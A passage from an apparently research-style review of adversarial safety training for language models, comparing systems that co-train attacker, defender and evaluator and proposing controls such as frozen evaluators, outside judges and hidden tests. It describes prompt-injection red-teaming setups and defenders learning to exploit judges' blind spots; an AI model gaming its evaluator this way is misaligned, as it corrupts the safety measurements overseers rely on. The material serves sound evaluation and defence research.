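Accuracy also counts all of the evaluator's mistakes equally, though some are worse than others. An evaluator that mistakes a refusal for useful guidance gives the defender too much credit, but the answer is still safe. Mistaking a harmful answer for useful guidance is worse because it rewards the defender for doing harm. Readers would need the evaluator's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to tell how often each mistake happens.

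The test set was probably easier than the evaluator's real work. Tan and colleagues took requests from the same four benchmarks they used to test the defender and had Qwen3-8B write three answers to each: safe guidance, a harmful answer and a refusal. They labelled each answer with the type they had asked for. A second system then labelled the answers, and they kept only those on which the two labels agreed. After further checks by experts, they had 3,000 examples.

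Discarding disagreements removes many of the borderline answers that an evaluator is most likely to misjudge. The instructions to Qwen3-8B also set a minimum of 600 characters for guidance or harmful content and a maximum of 100 words for refusals, so an evaluator could often recognise a refusal by its length. None of the answers came from the trained defender, whose answers the evaluator has to judge during training.

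The experiments do not show whether training the evaluator helped the defender. In one, Tan and colleagues removed the two outside models from the attacker's training, and its attacks became less successful. In another, they trained the attacker alone, with and without the diversity penalty. With the penalty, the attacker's diversity score was 0.156, compared with 0.588 in the full loop. But this experiment omitted both defender and evaluator training, so it cannot separate their effects.

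The paper reports no experiment, in the main text or the appendix, that freezes only the evaluator. Such an experiment would repeat the training with the original evaluator and have the same outside judge test the defenders from both runs. For the 14B model, the difference between the defenders might be small, since the trained evaluator gave the correct verdict on only about 12 more answers in every 1,000 than the original did.

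### Other ways to join the roles

Researchers disagree about whether attackers and defenders should share weights. Liu and colleagues value using one model because it takes less compute. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues add that training for the two roles pushes the shared weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by scaling the rewards separately for each role, which they found critical.

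AdvGame, a system that Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. The attacker tries to get a useful answer to a harmful request, or a safe deflection of a harmless one. Its reward is not the exact reverse of the defender's, because it could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. During training, a fixed language model compares pairs of answers and chooses the better one. GPT-4o judges most of the later tests.

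Paulus and colleagues tested whether training the attacker helps. When the attacker learned only to use the right format, attacks on the defender succeeded 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% when it also learned to attack better. Changing how the judge gave its verdict had an even larger effect. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, attack success rose to 30.8%, even though the rewards during training had looked better. The two judges' rewards are not directly comparable, which is why rising rewards inside a loop are poor evidence of safety.

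AdvGame also had a cost. The trained Llama model answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

MAGIC, developed by Wen and colleagues, also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and updates them alternately. Freezing the attacker reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender then answered only 81.2% of harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5% when the attacker kept learning. Training the attacker therefore gave a better balance between safety and usefulness, even though more attacks succeeded.

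Qwen3Guard supplied MAGIC's training rewards and judged most of its tests. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, attack success on undisguised HarmBench requests fell from 25.0% to 1.9%. In another test on such requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. MAGIC may have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard rates as safe, but this probably does not explain the whole gap, because Self-RedTeam was not trained with Qwen3Guard and its rate was also lower under Qwen3Guard (4.7%) than under GPT-4o (19.4%). Different testing software or a stricter judge could explain much of the difference.

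In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train two models to cooperate in a system called WaltzRL. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent labels the answer and suggests improvements. WaltzRL has no trained attacker, and its requests come from fixed collections. Another language model supplies the labels for the rewards. Unsafe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and wrongful refusals on another benchmark fell from 45.3% to 9.9%.

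The feedback agent remains part of the system after training, so it belongs to the defence and does not replace an assessor. It had to learn both to help the conversation agent and to judge that agent's answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that its labels became less accurate during training unless it was rewarded for helpful suggestions only when its labels were right.

Several newer systems combine the roles in similar ways. *ACEA* (2026) lists CHASE, AdvGRPO and Be-Your-Own-Red-Teamer alongside Self-RedTeam and MAGIC. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes another, SSP, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. It criticises SSP and TriPlay-RL for storing safety knowledge in a model's weights, which limits further improvement and makes the knowledge hard to transfer to other models.

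### OpenAI's automated attacker

AI companies also use these loops on commercial products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defenders, which learned at the same time. The attacker specialises in prompt injections. Training it took about as much computing power as the main reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

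In a typical exercise, the defender is an assistant reading someone's email, and the attacker may change the text of one message to make the assistant leak private data. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, it earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

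For some tasks, a simple program can decide the result, for example by checking whether the defender revealed a secret PIN. This is like checking whether testers reached a flag in a bank's network. When the attacker tries to obtain harmful advice, the system scores the defender's answers against written criteria for harmfulness.

Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became stronger when trained against attackers that kept learning than against frozen attackers. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Adding defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human testers, although Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still think of kinds of attack it misses.

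OpenAI then used GPT-Red to both train and test GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. To keep the two uses apart, it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some types of task from training, including all software work by automated agents, and tested the model on attacks written by humans. In a separate exercise based on the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.

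Testing on the stronger attacks is more demanding than testing on a random selection. But both halves came from GPT-Red, so GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style. The human-written attacks are a better check on this. OpenAI still supplied the defender and most of the attacks, and ran the tests itself, so outsiders have to trust its choice of attacks and how it scored them.

### The case for joint training

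Developers traditionally collect attacks against a finished model, train the next version to resist them, and repeat. Liu and colleagues argue that this leaves the attacker practising against an old model and the defender preparing for old attacks. If both keep learning, the defender faces new attacks as soon as the attacker finds them.

The experiments mostly support this argument. Self-RedTeam's defenders did about 17% better on safety tests than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. Training against an attacker that kept learning also worked better in AdvGame and in OpenAI's experiments. MAGIC is a partial exception, because the defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks but wrongly refused more requests. AdvGame did not report refusals of harmless requests when comparing trained and fixed attackers, so part of the improvement could have come from a more cautious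 defender.

Joint training also needs relatively little time and human labour. Self-RedTeam took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, but a typical experiment took only two to four hours on four advanced chips. TriPlay-RL needs almost no human labelling. Human testers could not produce and grade attacks nearly this fast.

The argument for training the evaluator is more speculative. Tan and colleagues observe that a chess game has a clear winner and a mathematics problem has a correct answer, but harm depends on context. They conclude that fixed evaluators tend to be unreliable guides over the long term. An evaluator could indeed become outdated if the attacker develops disguises that the evaluator's training did not cover.

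But TriPlay-RL's evaluator learns from the votes of fixed models. If fixed evaluators become outdated, those voters should too, and the trained evaluator would learn their outdated judgements. A vote among several models may still be more reliable than one model's verdict, but this supports using several evaluators rather than training one inside the loop. Tan and colleagues warn that the loop may amplify the evaluator's errors, and call for outside validation where the stakes are high.

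### What the roles share

The roles can share weights, training data, rewards or a developer. The judge can share a developer with the other roles even when its weights are separate. For example, Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi co-wrote Self-RedTeam and also helped create WildGuard, its judge. The table compares the six main systems.

| System | Weights | Training data | Source of reward | Developer |
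|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Attacker and defender share one model; the evaluator is separate | Attacker and defender learn from the same exchanges | A fixed classifier scores both | One team trained the attacker and defender; two members helped to create the classifier |
| TriPlay-RL | Three separate models that start as copies of one | All three learn from the same exchanges | The trained evaluator scores attacker and defender; outside models label its training data | One team trained all three |
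| AdvGame | Separate models | Attacker and defender learn from the same exchanges | A fixed language model judges both | One team trained the attacker and defender; the judge comes from the same model family as the defender |
| MAGIC | Separate models | Attacker and defender learn from the same exchanges | A fixed classifier scores both | One team trained the attacker and defender, using a classifier made by others |
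| WaltzRL | Separate conversation and feedback agents; no trained attacker | Both agents learn from the same conversations | A language model supplies labels for both | One team trained both agents |
| GPT-Red | Separate models; the attacker starts as a copy of GPT-5.5 | Attacker and defenders learn from the same exchanges | Programs and written criteria score both | OpenAI trained the attacker and defenders and set the scoring rules |

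## Whether a co-trained evaluator still counts as an independent check

TriPlay-RL trains its evaluator in the loop and uses it to grade the defender's answers throughout, so the developers have a safety figure by the end of a run. It is less clear how much others should rely on that figure.

A co-trained evaluator's scores arguably deserve very little weight as an independent check. Training rewards the defender for good scores, so it may learn to earn them without becoming safer. An evaluator that starts as a copy of the defender probably overlooks many of the same mistakes, and training the two together can make those mistakes more common.

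### Rewarding a score makes it less reliable

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Because human ratings are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences, then optimised a language model to score well with one of the small models and checked its answers with the large one. The scores from the small model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

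They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. Two formulas fitted the large model's score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors reduce them. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score reaches 2.5 at a distance of 5 and falls to zero at 10.

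Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model. But no people judged the answers in the 2022 experiments, and the large and small reward models had the same design. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between the models might make the results differ from those with human raters.

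Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoided this problem by training small language models to solve school maths problems with known answers. Other language models judged each solution without seeing the answer key, and the judges' weights stayed fixed. The table shows results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, tested on 200 problems outside its training set.

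| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Answer key | No judge | 33% → 32% |

By the end, the 3B judge accepted 91 of every 100 answers although only 25 were correct, so it accepted at least 66 wrong ones. The mistakes could be hard to spot. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, a model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

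The small model did not clearly improve even when the reward came from the answer key, so the judges cannot be the only reason for its lack of progress. They probably did cause the drops in accuracy, because the answer key produced no comparable drop. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points with the answer key, but with every judge it finished no higher than it had started.

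Wang kept the judges frozen, so fixing an evaluator's weights evidently does not stop a model from learning to exploit it. The judge's quality mattered more, as judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be harder to fool. This is one researcher's study of small models and 12 model-judge combinations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models or to judgements about harm.

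Safety training has produced better results than this. Self-RedTeam's gains mostly held up when scored by judges that had not supplied its rewards. Using a score as a training reward makes it a less reliable measure, but the defender can still improve.

### Models share mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To find out whether they also share mistakes, researchers have to subtract the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a match of 82%. A standard measure of the excess is

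κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

They then had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had to rely on their own knowledge to assess each answer. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84.

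Part of this correlation exists because better models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

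The control may be incomplete because a model's skill at multiple choice can differ from its skill at writing answers. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not establish causation. Doing so would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design.

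Training can also pass a judge's preferences on to the model it later judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 requests. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than it does on average across both judges. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 40% of those judged by Gemini. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate with its own teacher is 20% higher than its average. The final score averages this figure over the two students.

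| How the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from comparisons between the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges had similar preferences and favoured both students.

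Earlier studies found that language models prefer their own writing and sometimes recognise it. Recognition does not seem to explain preference leakage, because the judges identified their students' answers at about chance level. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

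The highest scores may overstate the problem in closed-loop training, where the evaluator grades the defender's answers but does not write them. When the large models only chose between pairs of answers, which is closer to what an evaluator does, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. But the loop repeats the grading over many rounds, and leakage was worse on subjective questions than in mathematics. Judging harm is often subjective, but none of these three studies tested judges on harmful answers.

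### How many judges is a panel worth?

Developers often use several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's mistakes. TriPlay-RL's evaluator, for example, is trained on the votes of several outside models. But extra votes add little if these models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose n judges score the same answers, each judge's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

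σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average error of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Upper limit |
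|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | None |
| 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula assumes all the judges' errors vary by the same amount. The formula also assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated. Because it describes an average, it is only a rough guide to a majority vote.

The correlation in the formula must be between the judges' errors. Good judges will agree on most verdicts even if their errors are unrelated, because some answers are harmful and others are not. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studies repeated verdicts from one model, therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found can't be used in the formula either, because it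 is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is not a correlation.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same result.

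The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual skill would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than one from nine independent judges.

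A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions as judges to check labels for online shopping. It estimated that they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. These correlations imply that a second judge would add about 0.3 of an independent vote if it came from the same family as the first, and about 0.5 if it came from another.

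Training may also change how correlated the panel members' errors are. The members might often disagree about ordinary chatbot answers but all miss phishing messages written as poems. If training makes such poems more common, the panel will be a weaker check than it was when first measured.

### How a loop can make errors grow

Suppose a defender gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The evaluator catches 80 of the harmful answers but misclassifies the other 20, all phishing poems, as helpful guidance. Its sensitivity is 0.8, and the reported failure rate is 8% if there are no false alarms.

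Training rewards the defender for the poems and penalizes it for the other harmful answers. After more training, it might write 160 poems and only five other harmful answers. The reported rate would fall to 0.5% while the true rate rose from 10% to 16.5%. The evaluator's sensitivity would drop to 0.03, even though its weights had not changed, because most of the defender's mistakes would now be the kind that the evaluator misses.

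These numbers are invented, but something similar happened in Wang's experiments. During training, the 3B judge at first accepted 27% of the small model's wrong answers and later accepted 86%.

Training the evaluator could either correct or reinforce its mistake of treating phishing poems as helpful. If its labels come from people or models that recognise the poems as harmful, it will see more examples of the mistake and can learn to correct it. If the labellers also miss the harm, adding more examples will reinforce the mistake.

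The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without outside grounding, an evaluator and the model it trains can settle on shared shortcuts. Tan and colleagues warn of a similar danger in TriPlay-RL, and call their evaluator "an evolving approximation rather than a definitive authority on safety".

Neither warning is a measurement. The improved accuracy of TriPlay-RL's evaluator is only weak evidence that its errors were not growing, because the test left out the trained defender's answers. For the same reason, the test cannot establish Tan and colleagues' claim that the evaluator strongly resists exploitation.

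### What the loop's own score can show

The loop's score can still be evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the score would improve even if the system were no safer.

Suppose a co-trained evaluator's score improves in 95 of every 100 training runs that make the defender safer, and in 80 of every 100 that do not. Someone who thought a run had a 50% chance of making the defender safer should raise that to only 54% after seeing the score improve. If the score on an outside test improves in 90 of every 100 successful runs and 20 of every 100 unsuccessful ones, seeing that score improve should raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 82%.

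Nobody knows the real figures for safety training. In Wang's experiments, the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but the model's accuracy did not clearly improve in any of them. The acceptance rate alone therefore did not show whether a model had improved.

A poor score from a co-trained evaluator is more informative than a good one. If the evaluator shares the defender's blind spots but still finds many failures, and few of them are false alarms, an outside evaluator would probably find them too. Developers can therefore use a poor score as a reason to abandon a training run, even if a good score is weak support for releasing a model.

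### Is an up-to-date evaluator better than an independent one?

Defenders of co-training reply that independence is of little use if the evaluator is out of date. Several experiments support this. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained agents with a critic model and found that they eventually performed worse when the critic stayed frozen. In a shopping task, agents with a frozen critic did well early but fell behind later. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compared an evaluator trained on the current model's answers with one that kept training on the original model's answers. The first gained more, and the second could get worse.

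In *J-Zero* (2026), one model sets tasks, another solves them and a third judges the solutions. A version with a frozen judge kept pace at first, then stopped improving when the solver's answers became too good for the judge to tell the better ones from the worse.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers replace the reward model k times at equal intervals, the final true score rises by β·d·log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. This assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances can be added together. In their example, however, each new reward model learns from fresh human ratings, so the evaluator improves because of information from outside the loop.

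J-Zero is harder to explain this way, since it uses no outside data or human feedback. But some of its tests have answers that a program can check, so its developers can tell whether the solver has really improved. A chatbot's developers usually have no set of correct answers for judging whether a response is harmful.

These results are a good reason to update the evaluator during training. They do not show that it is independent, because they mostly measure how well the trained model performs, not which of its failures the evaluator misses. An up-to-date evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 would be better for reporting a failure rate than an independent one with a sensitivity of 0.6, but someone outside the training loop would have to measure that 0.9 sensitivity by labelling recent answers.

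### Does an outside judge solve the problem?

A judge from another company may also share the defender's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. On the collection where pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, sharing a company added about two percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy added more than five. Goel and colleagues saw the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one only with models from other developers.

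Independence may be hardest to find among the strongest models, which developers most want to use as judges. Having another company do the evaluation removes a financial conflict of interest more reliably than it removes blind spots that the evaluator shares with the model being tested.

The outside judge still has an advantage over the loop's evaluator because the defender has never received rewards from it, and so has had no chance to learn the mistakes that only this judge makes. Suppose the evaluator misses ten kinds of harmful answer and the outside judge misses four of those ten. If the defender has learned to produce all ten, the outside judge will catch the other six. An outside judge that shares some of the evaluator's errors will therefore understate the rate of harmful answers, but probably by less than the evaluator does.

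### Training is not assessment

The best defence of closed-loop training is that an evaluator can help improve a defender even if it can't be trusted to assess the final result, just as a school doesn't need an independent examiner to mark every piece of homework. If developers publish only figures from an outside test, combining the roles during training affects how good the defender becomes, and the outside test measures how good it is.

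This reply is largely right. It also changes what critics should ask for, because an evaluator trained in the loop does not compromise a measurement that does not use its scores. The problem arises when developers present the loop's score as a safety result or do not say which judge produced a figure.

Using a different judge for the final test does not by itself keep optimisation and evaluation separate. If developers try many versions of a model and release the one that does best on the outside test, they are using that test to optimise. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single answers.

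Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the outside test measures each with a standard error of one percentage point. The version with the lowest measured rate will score about 3.1% on average, purely by chance. If the developers chose that version and published its score, the figure would be too low even though they had trained none of the versions on the test. They could avoid this by choosing a version with one test and reporting its result on another.

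### The experiment that is missing

The conclusion that a co-trained safety evaluator gradually loses the ability to detect its own defender's failures is an inference from studies in separate settings. Gao et al. and Wang measured how training exploits frozen evaluators. The studies of shared errors tested judges on exam questions, sentence comparisons and general requests. The comparisons of updated and frozen evaluators measured the trained model's performance.

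*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) used a similar design to compare two guard models, one trained for ten rounds with a fixed archive and the other for ten rounds with a changing one. Both were tested on the same episodes. They made the same number of false alarms on unfamiliar harmless episodes, but the equal totals hide that the changing archive had corrected two false alarms and introduced two new ones. However, the comparison covers only one pair of training runs, and the guards would form part of a defence.

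Researchers could test this directly by training two identical defenders, one with a co-trained evaluator and one with a frozen copy of that evaluator. They would save answers from both defenders at regular intervals over many rounds. Both evaluators and an outside judge that had supplied no rewards would then grade all the saved answers. People who did not know where each answer came from would label a sample to provide the ground truth.

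If co-training makes errors grow, the co-trained evaluator's sensitivity to its own defender's failures should fall over time, and fall further than the outside judge's on the same answers. If the main danger is an outdated evaluator, the frozen one should do worst. Both effects could occur together, with the co-trained evaluator beating the frozen one but still missing failures that the outside judge catches. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because the results of a single run could be due to chance.

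Labelling would probably be the largest cost. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.9 to within six percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 100 harmful answers from each defender at each stage. If 5% of a defender's answers were harmful, they would have to label about 2,000 answers to find that many. Two defenders at five stages would require 20,000 labels. The researchers could save money by labelling only the answers on which the evaluators disagreed, but they would miss errors that all the evaluators shared.

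## Technical controls that restore an independent check

The chatbot's reported failure rate fell from 18.8% to 2.8%, which could have happened because the defender got better, the attacker got weaker or the assessor got worse. Engineers can find out which happened by taking parts of the test out of the training loop.

### Freezing the evaluator

A frozen evaluator separates the assessor from the training process. Before training starts, the engineers save a copy of the evaluator's weights and never update it. They can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has changed the weights. The copy takes very little storage, and grading with it takes no more compute than any other grading.

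Suppose the trained evaluator grades 1,000 answers and finds a failure rate of 2.8%. The engineers can have the frozen copy grade the same answers. If the frozen copy finds a rate of 18.8%, the trained evaluator has become worse at spotting harm. If it also finds 2.8%, the attacker or the defender must have changed. The engineers can then test the chatbot with attacks that are as strong as the original ones but were not used in its training.

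| What happened | Trained evaluator, current attacks | Frozen evaluator, current attacks | Frozen evaluator, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor got worse | 2.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Attacker got weaker | 2.8% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Defender got better | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

These figures assume that the frozen evaluator's error rates are the same on new answers as on old ones. The rates may differ if the evaluator also supplied the training rewards, because the chatbot may have learned to exploit its mistakes, as happened with Wang's frozen judges. It is safer to use one evaluator for training and another only for measurement.

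A frozen evaluator also goes out of date as attackers invent new disguises. Engineers can replace it between releases, but they should have the old and new evaluators grade the same batch of answers. Otherwise, readers could mistake a change of evaluator for a change in the chatbot.

### Using a judge from another family

Freezing an evaluator that began as a copy of the chatbot preserves the blind spots they shared at the start. A judge from another model family has different weights and usually somewhat different training data, so it may catch failures that the evaluator misses.

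In the 2.8% case, the weak evaluator caught 20 of the 200 harmful answers. An outside judge with the same false-alarm rate that caught 110 would report 11.8%. This is still too low, but the engineers could tell from the gap of nine percentage points that at least one judge was unreliable.

The engineers would learn less if the two judges agreed, because models from different families often make the same mistakes. They can reduce this problem by having people find some of the failures the evaluator missed, then choosing the judge that catches the most of them, which may not be the most accurate overall.

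Using another company's model costs money and may mean sending that company confidential answers. The company could also update the model during the test. Engineers can keep the answers private and the model unchanged by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves, although it may be less capable.

### Keeping attacks away from the developers

Developers who write the attacks on their own chatbot act as both attacker and defender, and outsiders can take over the attacker role. The outsiders prepare requests in private and send them only once the chatbot is final, so the developers cannot change its defences in response. Researchers who retested published defences had the same advantage.

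Outsiders need payment and time to learn how the chatbot works. Their attacks also become less useful after the first test. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company's logs will contain every request from that test, and the developers could train the next version on them. To avoid this, the outsiders can test a copy of the chatbot that they control or write new attacks for each version.

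Secrecy can fail in ordinary ways, as it did when guards at Y-12 received their test by email. Outsiders may reuse well-known tricks that the developers have already trained against. If one attacker writes both the training attacks and the hidden ones, as GPT-Red did for OpenAI, the chatbot may learn to recognise that attacker's style.

### Limiting what a hidden test reveals

Choosing between versions of the chatbot by their scores on a hidden test tends to make the final version look better than it is, even if developers never see the test.

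Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measured this effect with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 rows of 10,000 random numbers each and gave each row one of two labels at random, so no program could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They used half of the rows for training and half as the hidden test, then picked 500 columns that seemed related to the label in both halves. A simple classifier that used these columns scored over 63% accuracy, even on the hidden test.

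Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the developers and the hidden test. For the chatbot, it would work as follows:

1. The developers submit a version of the chatbot. The program calculates its failure rate on a practice set, which the developers can see, and on the hidden set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, the program reports the practice rate. It varies the threshold slightly at random.
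3. If they differ by more, the program reports the hidden rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Developers whose practice results are sound therefore learn little about the hidden set and do not use up the budget. In the experiment with random numbers, Thresholdout prevented the false gain in accuracy.

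Thresholdout works less well for rare failures. Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at four percentage points in their experiment. With that threshold, if a chatbot failed on none of the practice requests and 2.8% of the hidden ones, Thresholdout would usually report 0%. A lower threshold would require a larger hidden set.

The mathematical guarantee also requires about 1.4 million hidden examples if the developers want 100 answers that are all accurate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The theorem's formula is probably very cautious, since the experiment worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings than the proof needs. But even 10,000 attacks written by outsiders would cost a lot.

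A hidden safety test becomes unreliable after fewer uses if it gives detailed feedback, such as separate failure rates for phishing, weapons and medical advice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers a leaderboard that must track the best model under any weighting of several such criteria.

With a fixed number of criteria, the hidden set provably needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the hidden set must grow with the square root of the number of models submitted, so a hundred times as many models would require about ten times as many examples. These results cover the worst case, in which developers may use the feedback in any way they like.

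Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. Their program submitted thousands of random "routers", which choose one of two models to answer each question, and combined the most promising into a final entry. They then checked whether an entry that ranked first on the reused half of the questions also ranked first on the other half.

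The program produced such a false winner in 49% of trials on average when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. That rate rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed task-by-task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks.

It is not clear how often this happens in normal development. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary leaderboard use. But human teams submit far fewer entries than an automated search can. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that advanced language models searching for better programs exploited exposed tests even though nobody had presented the task as an attack.

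For a chatbot, the simplest precaution is to let developers test against the hidden set only a few times, report only the overall failure rate each time, and then replace the set. Developers can't tell from that rate which kinds of request to work on, so they also need a practice set they can study freely.

### Fixing the test plan in advance

An assessor who has already seen the results can choose a way of counting them that favours the defender. A plan written before testing prevents this. It should state which attacks the testers will use, how many times they will try each one, who will judge the answers, what counts as harm, and when the testers may discard an answer. Someone outside the team can keep a dated copy.

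The number of attempts matters especially, because repeating a request makes it more likely to work at least once. A team that picks the number after the test can make the same chatbot look almost safe or almost defenceless.

Writing a plan takes little work, but nobody can foresee every kind of failure, so the assessor should be free to report unexpected findings if they are marked as outside the plan. Testers can also follow a fixed plan exactly and still get a misleading figure if the plan is bad, for example because it names a weak judge.

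### Relabelling answers that passed

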